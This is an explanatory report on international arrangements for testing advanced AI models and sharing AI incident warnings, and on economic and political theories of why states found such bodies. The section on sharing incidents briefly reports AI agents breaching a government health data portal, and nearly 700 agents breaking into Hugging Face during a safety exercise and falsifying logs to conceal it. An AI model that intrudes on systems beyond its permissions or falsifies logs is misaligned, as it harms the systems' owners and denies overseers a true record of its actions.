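# International Bodies for AI Testing and Incident Sharing: Founding Charters, Design and Negotiation

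## What these bodies are and which ones exist

International bodies for AI testing and incident sharing are arrangements through which governments examine advanced AI systems together and warn one another when one causes harm. A testing body runs tests or decides how its members will run them. An incident-sharing body collects reports of things going wrong and passes them to governments that could use the warning. The oldest current arrangement dates from 2023 and the newest from September 2026. Other fields have had similar arrangements for much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear material for decades, and states report and investigate air accidents under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

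### Testing across borders

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, evaluators might give a model fifty tasks in breaking into computer networks and count how many it completes. The count depends on the model, but also on how many attempts it gets, which software tools it may use, how long it may work on each task, and what the scorers accept as success. Two teams that choose these conditions differently will get different numbers from the same system without either being wrong.

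Much of a testing body's work is agreeing on method. The main such body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links ten members' government institutes. It finished its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a page from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), how to keep settings and scoring comparable, and how to keep logs. It also covers elicitation, which means finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. An evaluator who skips elicitation may report that a model cannot do something that it simply did not do during the test.

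National offices, usually called AI institutes, do the testing. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This lets testers find out whether a model's help with a chemical weapon would be any good, whereas an ordinary customer who asked for that help would mostly learn whether the model refuses.

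The need for that kind of access is the first reason most governments cannot do the job alone. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build the most capable models, and people everywhere use them. A government elsewhere can buy a subscription and test the public version, but it can test a model before release, or without safeguards, only if the developer agrees. The developer's home government may also influence who gets access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

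Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in this way after its release in June 2026. By then the model could not be withdrawn, whatever the results.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that even the governments with the big developers can't manage by themselves. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, all American models, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer. This is a rough measure, since the American centre can work in classified settings and may have reported flaws that the companies didn't publish. Money probably explains much of the gap. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about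 an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), though Transformer puts the ratio nearer to one sixth. A bigger American budget might still not fill gaps in language testing, since Kenya's institute has far more reason than an office in Maryland to check how a model behaves in Swahili.

### Sharing incidents

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it could have caused harm but did not. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases. In one, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) had breached a government health data portal. This is an incident, but it would have been a near miss if the portal's defences had stopped the agent at the login page.

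The other case is harder to classify. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Definitions differ on whether an intrusion counts as harm when nobody can point to an injury or a loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a third term, *hazard*, for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The term covers near misses and many events that were not close to becoming incidents.

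The Australian case also shows why a national register is not enough. The victim was in one country and the developer in another. Officials in Canberra could see that something had entered their system, but the developer is better placed to know what the agent had been told to do and whether other copies were trying the same thing elsewhere. A government that sees only one strange failure in a year will also tend to attribute it to bad luck. If five governments each saw one and shared the details, they might find that the same model was responsible for all five.

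There are two basic designs. A *registry* is a collection of reports that people can search for patterns. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a registry that draws on news coverage, so it misses anything the press doesn't report. An *incident channel* is an agreed line that one government uses to warn another, quickly and usually in private. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. A channel could carry news of a laboratory accident that no journalist has heard about, provided the laboratory has told its own government.

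### The legal vocabulary

In the broad sense, a *charter* is the founding document of an international body, whatever its legal status. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, but a one-page joint statement by ten governments can also serve as a charter.

A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds states under international law. ICAO, for example, rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944. To be bound by a treaty, a state must usually *ratify* it, which means formally confirm its consent, often after a vote in parliament. Signing is not usually enough. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, but in 1999 the Senate voted against ratifying it. A treaty with many parties typically enters into force, or begins to bind, only once a set number of states have ratified it.

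*Soft law* consists of written commitments that are not legally binding. Governments can agree to them quickly and drop them easily. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union pledged to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI.

A *secretariat* is the permanent staff that runs a body between meetings of its members. The IAEA has a large one in Vienna, with inspectors, laboratories and lawyers. By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the US-China channel or what would happen after an alert.

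### The existing arrangements

Five sets of arrangements matter most. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue form one set, but the table lists them separately because they have different members and do different work.

| Official name | Founded | Legal form | Members | Tests models or collects incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until December 2025, International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | 2024 | Soft law: joint statement | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Tests models, through its members' institutes |
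| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Neither; assesses existing research |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | The same resolution | Open to all UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part | Neither; a forum for discussion |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | November 2023 | A project of an existing treaty organisation, with no charter of its own | The OECD's member countries (38 in 2025) | Collects incidents, from news reports |
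| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed 16 July 2026 | Treaty | 29 signatories on the first day, at least 34 by 31 July 2026 | Neither, going by its listed functions |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Soft law: parallel summit statements | China, United States | Meant to carry incident warnings; no testing |

No arrangement in the table covers both testing and incident sharing. Arrangements with a firmer legal form also don't necessarily do more practical work. The Network's institutes test models, although it is based on a non-binding joint statement. WAICO has a treaty, but its listed functions include neither model testing nor an incident registry.

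China proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed about two weeks later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so the figure of 29 that still circulates is out of date.

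WAICO's purpose is less settled than its membership. Its broad stated aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and to keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". According to a summary by RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. The standards work could eventually include standards for testing, but that would require a new decision by the members.

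WAICO, by contrast, is included because its agreement is a recent example of a full treaty charter for an organisation devoted to AI. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Governments that found such an organisation have to settle matters that a joint statement can leave vague, such as who may join, who pays and how a member leaves. The founders of a treaty body that did test models would have to settle the same matters.

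### "Super intelligence" and the renamed American centre

Since autumn 2026 the US government has often written "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that "SI" covers exactly what the existing legal definition of AI covers, and that agencies need not rewrite older regulations or contracts.

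This can mislead readers, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In an American document, a mishap with an ordinary chatbot would count as an "SI incident."

After the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments used different names for the same dialogue and the same incident channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Korea Times also reported, citing the White House, that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's list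 uses "AI" throughout.

The American testing centre has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By 12 October 2026 it was using its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Older documents and some entries on the centre's website still use the earlier acronym, CAISI.

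The second renaming barely changed the center's tasks. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one from June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The tasks include making voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating foreign systems, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The American member of the Network therefore works with the other members on science while also advocating for American industry.

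Other changes at the centre matter more to its partners than its name. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and in November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreign institutes can still test alongside the centre if it does not publish, but they will find it harder to compare results with it.

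## Lower future bargaining costs as a reason to found a body

Ten governments that want to test one AI model together can sign an agreement covering only that model. Founding a permanent body takes longer and costs more. According to one influential explanation, which began as a theory about companies, states do it anyway because they expect to need many later agreements, and a body makes each one easier to negotiate.

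### From companies to governments

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist. Economists of his day described an economy coordinated by prices, with nobody in charge. In such an economy, a furniture maker could buy each hour of sawing, sanding and bookkeeping from whoever offered the best price that morning. Coase answered that buying this way has its own costs, because the buyer has to find out the going prices and then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for every exchange. A company replaces these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions, within limits, for a wage.

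Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the need will recur. The economics textbook *No Free Lunch* gives the example of building a house. Someone building only one will probably hire a carpenter, a plumber and an electrician as separate contractors, while a construction firm with steady work may do better to employ them.

*Transaction costs* are the money and time spent finding partners, gathering information, bargaining, and monitoring an agreement, excluding the cost of what is agreed. If two AI institutes split the computing bill for a test, the weeks their lawyers spend negotiating the split are a transaction cost, but the bill is not. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) quotes with approval another economist's grouping of these costs into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

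Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, applied the idea to harm that one party does to another. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), gave the example of a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can still offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves both better off. The soot therefore stops whether or not the law allows it, and the law determines who pays.

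This result requires a clear law of liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. None of these conditions holds between states. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that if governments miss mutually beneficial deals because liability is unclear, information is poor and transaction costs are high, a standing arrangement is worth having when it eases at least one of those problems. He thought such arrangements did little to establish liability, since no court can force a state to pay, but much more to improve information and lower transaction costs.

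He called a standing arrangement a *regime*, meaning the principles, rules and procedures that governments expect one another to follow in a given field. A regime can exist without an organisation, but economic regimes usually include one, with a meeting place and a staff.

Because a regime must itself be negotiated, Keohane expected regimes only where separate deals would cost more than the same deals made within a regime plus the cost of setting the regime up. This is most likely where many issues arise and affect one another, which he called high *issue density*. AI testing and incident sharing probably fit this description. A duty to report dangerous incidents needs some view of which capabilities are dangerous. That view depends on how institutes test for them, and both depend on who may see confidential results. Governments that settled these matters in separate agreements could easily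 contradict themselves. With common rules, negotiators can check each new agreement against those rules instead of against every earlier agreement.

Density can also hinder agreement. Keohane pointed to the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, where the links between issues made a general settlement more useful but also harder to reach.

Keohane took part of his account of information from the economist Oliver Williamson. Williamson argued that people who know they are less well informed than the other side may refuse a deal that would benefit them. He also modelled groups of companies in which communication and cooperation reinforce each other. These groups settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation, and starting cooperation requires better conditions than maintaining it. Keohane saw the same pattern among governments, which find regimes easier to maintain than to create.

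### What the costs look like in AI

An institute looking for a foreign partner has to learn which office does the testing, what that office is good at and whether it has the authority to sign anything. This is harder when an office keeps changing its name and has no permanent director, as has happened at the American centre. A body that lists its members and a contact at each can't fill that vacancy, but it spares members from each having to find out whom to call. For incidents, the main problem with searching is delay, since a warning that takes two days to reach the right office may arrive too late.

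A body probably saves its members the most bargaining over test methods. Two institutes can compare results only if they have agreed on the test conditions. Suppose Japan agreed with Canada on ten attempts per task and with Kenya on one. Japan would have to run every test twice, and Canada and Kenya still couldn't compare their results with each other. The Network's guidance on benchmarks, settings and logs is meant to settle such choices for all ten members at once. The saving shrinks as models change, because a method designed for chatbots may be of little use for agents that work unattended for a day.

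The need to share secrets is a weaker reason to found a body. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards removed will want to know who can use it and who can read the results. Ten institutes that arranged this in pairs would need 45 confidentiality agreements, so a single common agreement saves a great deal of drafting. But any of the ten could then leak what is shared, and a member that distrusts even one of the others may continue to share its most sensitive findings only in pairs.

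A government that receives a foreign test report can't easily check whether the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities or stopped after the first refusal. Economists describe a similar problem in the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are defective and buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer less for every car, and owners of good ones may decide not to sell. Keohane argued that a regime helps by giving members standards for judging one another, and sometimes a staff that supplies all of them with the same information.

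He also argued that open governments are more credible partners than secretive ones, because outsiders can see how firmly officials support a commitment. On this reasoning, the American administration's ban on publishing the centre's assessments made bargaining harder for its partners, even if the work remained excellent.

Sharing can also weaken the incentive to test. An institute that receives nine other institutes' results may decide that it can test less itself. Insurers call this *moral hazard*. People with fire insurance, for example, may take less care with candles.

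Bargaining over incident warnings also includes settling what the sender gets in return. A government that tells another about a failure at one of its own companies suffers some embarrassment and gets no immediate benefit. If governments had to negotiate a separate bargain for every warning, they would send few of them, and the negotiations would take longer than the emergency. Keohane described a norm that avoids this problem, under which members help one another now on the general assumption that others will help them later. This norm only works if members expect the group to stay together.

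This suggests that governments should add incident sharing to a testing body they already have instead of founding a separate one. The members already know one another and have rules on secrecy, and Keohane expected each further issue to be easier to negotiate once a regime exists. No current arrangement combines testing and incident sharing, however, perhaps partly because, as Keohane also observed, bargains across issues are easiest when one department in each government handles all of them. An AI institute can trade help with one test for help with another, but it can't promise that a security ministry will share what it knows about an intrusion, and the ministry may see no reason to do so for the institute's benefit.

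### A worked example

A simple model shows how the number of members and the number of deals affect the decision to found a body. Its numbers are invented, except for the membership of ten, which matches the size of the Network.

Suppose N states face K new matters a year, and each matter requires an agreement between every pair of states. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs, so if each agreement costs c to negotiate, separate deals cost K·c·N(N−1)/2 a year. If the states have a body, each state deals with it once on each matter, again at cost c, and together they pay A a year for staff and meetings. The yearly total is then K·c·N + A.

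With ten states, two matters a year, c = 1 and A = 30, separate deals cost 90 and dealing through the body costs 50. The body saves 40 a year. Other sizes give very different results:

| Members (N) | Separate deals | Through a body | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 34 | −32 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 8 | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 380 | 70 | 310 |

Two states form only one pair, so a body has no separate negotiations to consolidate. Even if the body cost nothing to run, their bargaining costs would be 4 rather than 2, because each would deal with the body instead of directly with the other. The US-China incident channel therefore needs some other justification, such as speed in an emergency. With ten members, the saving depends heavily on the number of matters. It rises from 40 to 110 with four matters a year and falls to 5 with one.

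Founding the body also has a one-off cost, F, which covers drafting the charter, the summit and the hiring. The savings come later, so governments value them less. Let δ be the weight they put on next year's savings relative to this year's. Savings of 40 a year that start next year and continue indefinitely are worth 40(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 40·δ/(1−δ). Founding the body is worthwhile if F is below that figure. F must be below 360 if δ = 0.9, and below 40 if δ = 0.5.

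δ reflects more than patience. It also covers the chance that the body will stop being useful, because a new government pulls out or the technology changes. If governments with δ = 0.9 think there is a one-in-five chance each year that their body becomes irrelevant, the effective weight falls to 0.72 and the limit to about 103. Fast progress in AI thus has two opposite effects. It produces more matters to settle each year, and it makes any particular set of rules less likely to last.

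The model also explains why bodies that nobody would found today can persist. Suppose the founders spent 200 when δ was 0.9, and δ then fell to 0.5. They would no longer spend 200 on a new body. But they can't recover the money, and the existing body still saves them 40 a year, so they keep it. Keohane used this reasoning to explain how the postwar monetary and trade regimes outlasted the American dominance that helped create them.

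The weakest assumption is that states without a body would negotiate in pairs. They could instead hold one conference for each matter and invite every state. Each state would again pay c, and finding a host, agreeing on an agenda and deciding who may attend would cost a further h per conference. With K matters a year and an annual running cost of A, the body would then save only K·h − A. If h is 10 and A is 30, the body loses 10 a year when there are two matters and breaks even when there are three.

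The advantage of a body over conferences is that its members don't have to set up the same negotiation repeatedly. This advantage is much smaller than the one over 45 separate deals, and conferences are the more realistic comparison for governments that already meet at AI summits.

The model may overstate the saving, because ten states may find it harder to agree on one text than two do. If each state's cost of dealing through the body were 2 instead of 1, the yearly saving in the main example would fall from 40 to 20. The model may also understate the saving, because it leaves out standing rules that make each deal easier to negotiate, an effect central to Keohane's argument. Even two states could gain from a standing arrangement if they dealt with each other often enough and no longer had to agree each time on what a message meant or who could read it.

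### Why charters leave the answers open

Even when a body is founded to save on later bargaining, its founders can't settle everything in the charter, because they don't know what will come up. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that might arise.

Coase described an early version of the idea in 1937. The longer a contract runs, the harder it is for a buyer to know what he will want from the supplier, and the less sensible it is to specify it in advance. So the contract sets limits on what the buyer may ask and leaves the details until later. An accountant's employment contract, for example, doesn't list every account she will examine over the next ten years.

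An AI charter faces a severe form of the same difficulty. If the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had drawn up a list of reportable incidents in November 2023, they might well have included a chatbot that helped somebody make a weapon. They would have been much less likely to include agents breaking into another company's platform during a safety exercise, as happened at Hugging Face. A government that did not report such an event could truthfully say that it was not on the list. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) noted the general problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, writing that unforeseen events make it unclear what counts as breaking an agreement.

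A charter can make later negotiations easier by setting out who may propose a new category of incident, who decides whether to adopt it, and how long members have to object. Keohane thought this was the main purpose of regimes. In his account, governments keep negotiating, but the rules give them stable expectations of one another and working relationships through which to adapt when something new turns up.

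In a company, the employer fills the gaps by giving orders. Governments rarely let anyone give them orders, so they rely on votes, consensus or expert committees, which are slower. They also know that whoever controls the procedure will have a large say in later decisions. A state that expects to lose most votes will resist a voting rule as stubbornly as it would an unfavorable decision.

Leaving matters open therefore makes a body easier to found, but by less than it first appears, and it postpones some of the bargaining. A charter can also be too vague to reduce later bargaining at all. If it neither settles a question nor provides a way to settle it, members start from scratch each time the question arises. Keohane observed that states like vague rules because such rules avoid quarrels and preserve freedom of action, but he expected governments to place more value on regimes with regular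 procedures, which give them better information about one another.

### Who pays for the body

The argument so far assumes that the founders act as a group, comparing total costs with total savings. But governments decide separately, and each would like the others to bear the costs. This is an old objection to Keohane's argument, and he accepted much of it. Coordination is often a *public good*, meaning that states can benefit from it whether or not they contributed, and groups usually produce too little of a public good.

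In the worked example, a saving of 40 a year, shared equally among ten members, gives each of them 4. At δ = 0.9 that is worth 36 to each member. If founding the body costs 200, the group gains 160, but no member would pay for it alone. All ten would be better off if each contributed 20, but each would be better off still if the other nine paid. Keohane wrote that a regime needs an entrepreneur, usually a government, that expects to gain more for itself than it spends on organising the others. Power-based theories start from the case of a dominant state that gains enough to take on this role.

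Smaller groups can sometimes solve the problem by excluding those who don't contribute. Coase gave the example of commodity exchanges, whose members write detailed trading rules and can exclude anyone who breaks them. The right to trade there is so valuable that the threat of losing it is usually enough to make members comply. A testing body could reserve unpublished results, shared test tasks and places in joint tests for members that contribute.

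Members can exclude a government from information but not from the safety that results from it. If a joint test leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, the model becomes safer in every country that uses it. Excluding a government from incident warnings can even harm the members, since attackers may use its unprotected computers against them. Exclusion could therefore help fund a testing body, but it is a poor way to fund an incident channel.

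Experience with joint research is discouraging. A 1979 study cited by Keohane found severe free-riding in the energy research programme of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the oil crisis of 1973–74. Commercial interests and national rivalries seemed to have blocked extensive cooperation in the programme. AI testing also involves many commercial interests and national rivalries.

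Keohane added that weak states may be more eager than strong ones to share research, because they have much to gain and little to give, and that such a venture fails without the strong states. A testing body with many members may therefore still lack the resources it needs, depending partly on whether the institutes with the most money and the best access to models contribute in proportion.

### Why durable bodies are harder to found

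In the worked example, giving more weight to the future (a higher δ) only helps, because it makes a body worth founding even if it is harder to negotiate. The example leaves out an effect that Fearon showed, which is that giving more weight to the future also makes the founding negotiation harder.

He divided cooperation into two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then they have to keep it. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree about which is better. Each deal is a point on a line from 0 to 1, where a deal at point z gives State 1 a benefit of z a year and State 2 a benefit of 1 − z. State 1 wants the deal at x, and State 2 wants the deal at y, which is lower than x. Until one of them gives way, they lose w₁ and w₂ a year, respectively, by going without an agreement.

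Once they have a deal, each can gain by cheating until the other notices. Call the yearly gain from cheating a, the time before the other side notices and responds Δ, and the yearly rate at which states discount the future r. Patient states have a low r. If any cheating ends cooperation for good once the other side has noticed it, State 1 will keep its word as long as

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + w₁)/(a − z)].

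State 2 faces the same condition with w₂ in place of w₁ and 1 − z in place of z. Patience and quick detection both reduce the left-hand side, so they make a deal easier to keep. Earlier theorists of cooperation had stressed this part of the argument.

In the bargaining stage patience has the opposite effect. A state that holds out successfully gets the better deal for as long as the deal lasts, and that prize is worth (x − y)/r. The lower r is, the bigger the prize, and waiting another month seems a smaller sacrifice. If neither side gives way at once, the average time to agreement is

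(x − y) / (r[1 + w₁ + w₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon gave an example with x = 1, y = 0, both waiting costs equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. In the slowest case his model allows, the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year and wait a year on average. Halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average wait.

Trade negotiations seem to fit this argument. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon's interpretation was that they fought so hard over the terms because they expected the agreement to hold.

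In the break-even calculation, F therefore rises with the expected life of the body. Durable bodies can still be worth founding, because the value of the agreement rises too. Fearon's formula implies an expected loss from waiting of (x − y)/r, which is the value of the difference the states are fighting over. As states become more patient, this loss and the value of the agreement grow in the same proportion. In his example, the two states together gain 11 a year from an agreement and are fighting over 1, so waiting uses up one eleventh of the gain at any discount rate. The share lost is greater when the dispute is large compared with the common benefit. By this measure, an argument over which city hosts the secretariat should do little damage, while one over who may inspect whose developers could do a lot.

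The calculation is probably too favorable to slow negotiations about AI. Fearon held the cost of going without an agreement constant, but that cost may rise while governments wait if each new generation of models can do more harm. However, he acknowledged that the model allows only two possible deals. When states can compromise between the two, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if states know each other's limits, though long standoffs remain possible if they don't.

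Bargaining can go faster with more than two parties, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. Fearon cited the negotiations over the Single European Act in the 1980s, when France and Germany let Britain know that they might make their own arrangement. The threat has little force against a state that the others need. A testing body could start without most governments, but one that left out the United States might lose its easiest route to American developers' unreleased models.

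Fearon's argument also gives a reason to be wary of quick agreements. He wrote that governments that don't expect to be able to enforce a deal may skip serious bargaining and sign something vague. WAICO, which has no listed role in testing or incident sharing, went from proposal to signature in about a year. Its founders may have agreed quickly because they had little to disagree about, although China's leading role could also explain the speed.

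Hard bargaining at the start can still be worthwhile, because it may make later bargaining easier. Fearon suggested that regimes help in this way because earlier settlements become precedents, rules set who may make which proposals and when, and a government that blocks agreement risks being blamed for damaging the whole arrangement.

### Whether the savings are real

Hardly anyone has measured how much an international body lowers states' bargaining costs. Governments don't publish what a negotiation cost them, and nobody can observe what the same deals would have cost without the body. Keohane conceded that even issue density is hard to measure, since no one can say exactly how many issues a field contains. Fearon had similar trouble measuring patience and relied on rough comparisons. He observed, for instance, that border disputes, whose settlements should last a very long time, often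 drag on for years, while governments usually agree quickly on a joint operation to steady a currency.

One attempt to test the theory, *International Cooperation Revisited* (2000), considers transaction costs in the Swiss Confederation of 1815. But the Swiss cantons were neighbours that had dealt with each other for centuries, so they are a doubtful guide to how much a network would reduce transaction costs between AI institutes in Nairobi and Tokyo.

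Defenders of the theory can reply that some of its predictions can be tested without measuring the bargaining costs of each negotiation. Standing bodies should be more common where governments have many connected matters to settle. Members should also reach agreements faster with one another than with outsiders on similar questions. AI institutes could easily check the second prediction by recording how many months pass between the proposal of a joint test and its start, and how much of that time they spend on terms they have negotiated before. If the tenth joint test takes as long to arrange as the first, the body isn't reducing their bargaining costs much.

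Even if a body measurably lowered later bargaining costs, that wouldn't show that states founded it for this reason. Keohane warned against assuming that an institution exists because of the useful things it does, since it may have arisen for other reasons and proved useful afterwards. In biology, natural selection removes what doesn't work, but states rarely disappear, so a wasteful arrangement between them can last a long time. Lower bargaining costs therefore explain the founding only if the founders expected them and acted on that expectation. The founders' public statements are weak evidence of this, because a government that wants prestige or influence from a new body also has reason to talk about efficiency.

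## Other explanations of why states found such bodies

Governments may found an international body even when it will save them little bargaining. They may want to lock in an advantage, hand a delicate job to someone neutral, get away from an older body they can't reform, or respond to an accident. Political scientists have a theory for each of these motives. The theories can all explain why a body exists, but they predict different members and charter terms.

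### Power and the division of gains

Realism explains world politics as a competition for power. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, John Mearsheimer (1994) argued that states fear one another because no authority stands above them and none can be certain of another's intentions. They therefore care about *relative gains*, and may refuse a deal that helps them if it helps a rival more. In his account, states still cooperate at times, but the strongest shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power. Mearsheimer described NATO as essentially an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and credited the balance of power, more than the alliance, with keeping the peace.

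Relative gains matter in AI testing because developers can use testers' methods too. An institute that shows a rival how to bring out a model's best performance at hacking also shows the rival's companies how to get more from their own models. On this view, the United States and China might exchange warnings but keep their test methods to themselves, which is roughly what they agreed to do in September 2026. Realists would also expect a charter to favour its most powerful founder, and its terms to change when power shifts.

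Institutions often fail to change in that way. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal noted in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that Japan and Germany still had modest roles in the United Nations because they could not reverse the 1944–45 decision to keep them off the Security Council. John Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer in 1995, argued that American policymakers after the war had wanted institutions as well as power, and had backed the UN and NATO over the objections of realists at home. Mearsheimer predicted that after the Cold War NATO must either disappear or rebuild itself around the new balance of power, but this prediction is hard to test because it covers so many outcomes.

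In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner (1991) gave power a narrower role. In the transaction-cost account, states miss good deals because bargaining is difficult and information is poor. Krasner found that disputes over radio, telecommunications and satellite imaging were mostly about which deal to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

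Suppose the British and Japanese institutes each have their own test software. If both use the British software, Britain gains 3 and Japan gains 2, and if both use the Japanese software, the gains are reversed. If each keeps its own, they can't compare results and neither gains anything. Making meetings cheaper wouldn't settle which software to adopt. Fearon's model explains why they might wait a long time before one gives way, while Krasner's argument is about which one does.

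In his cases, governments created no regime for broadcasting across borders or for photographing other countries from space, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did create regimes for telecommunications and for dividing the radio spectrum, where no state could impose its preferred terms alone, and the rules later changed as national power changed. The difference between the two groups makes technical sense, because a state with satellites can take pictures without permission, but two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other.

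AI testing resembles both situations. The strongest states can test open-weight models without asking anyone, so they have little need for a common arrangement for those tests. Getting comparable test results is more like sharing the spectrum, since no state can do it alone.

Power can also explain why states join a body that leaves them worse off. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a few strong states can sometimes go ahead by themselves, and that the others can then no longer keep the status quo. Those other states have to choose between joining and being left out, even if they would have preferred to have no such body.

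*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes a case that fits this pattern. In the 1980s, developed countries wanted stronger patent protection, but developing countries could resist it in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. The developed countries moved the subject into the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Developing countries then had to accept the resulting 1994 agreement or lose the tariff cuts that came with membership.

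Something similar could happen in AI if large markets allowed only models certified under one body's tests. Countries with their own developers might join even if they thought the tests unfair. A long list of signatories therefore shows that each country preferred joining to staying out once the others had joined, but it is weak evidence that the body benefits all of them.

### Handing the work to a neutral expert

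Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, explained formal organisations by what they do for states, stressing two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives work to a single staff, while independence makes some actions acceptable that would cause offence if one government did them to another. For instance, a finance minister may take advice on budget cuts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when taking the same advice from the US Treasury would be politically impossible.

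The argument applies readily to AI. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give the American testing centre an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and an American developer is just as unlikely to give one to the Chinese government. A laboratory that answered to neither government could conceivably get models from developers in both countries. Founders who wanted such a laboratory should write a charter that guarantees its income, places it in a country outside the rivalry and forbids members to instruct its staff. The IAEA's inspectors in Vienna are the usual precedent. Among the AI bodies, the UN's scientific panel comes closest, since its experts don't represent governments, but it does no testing.

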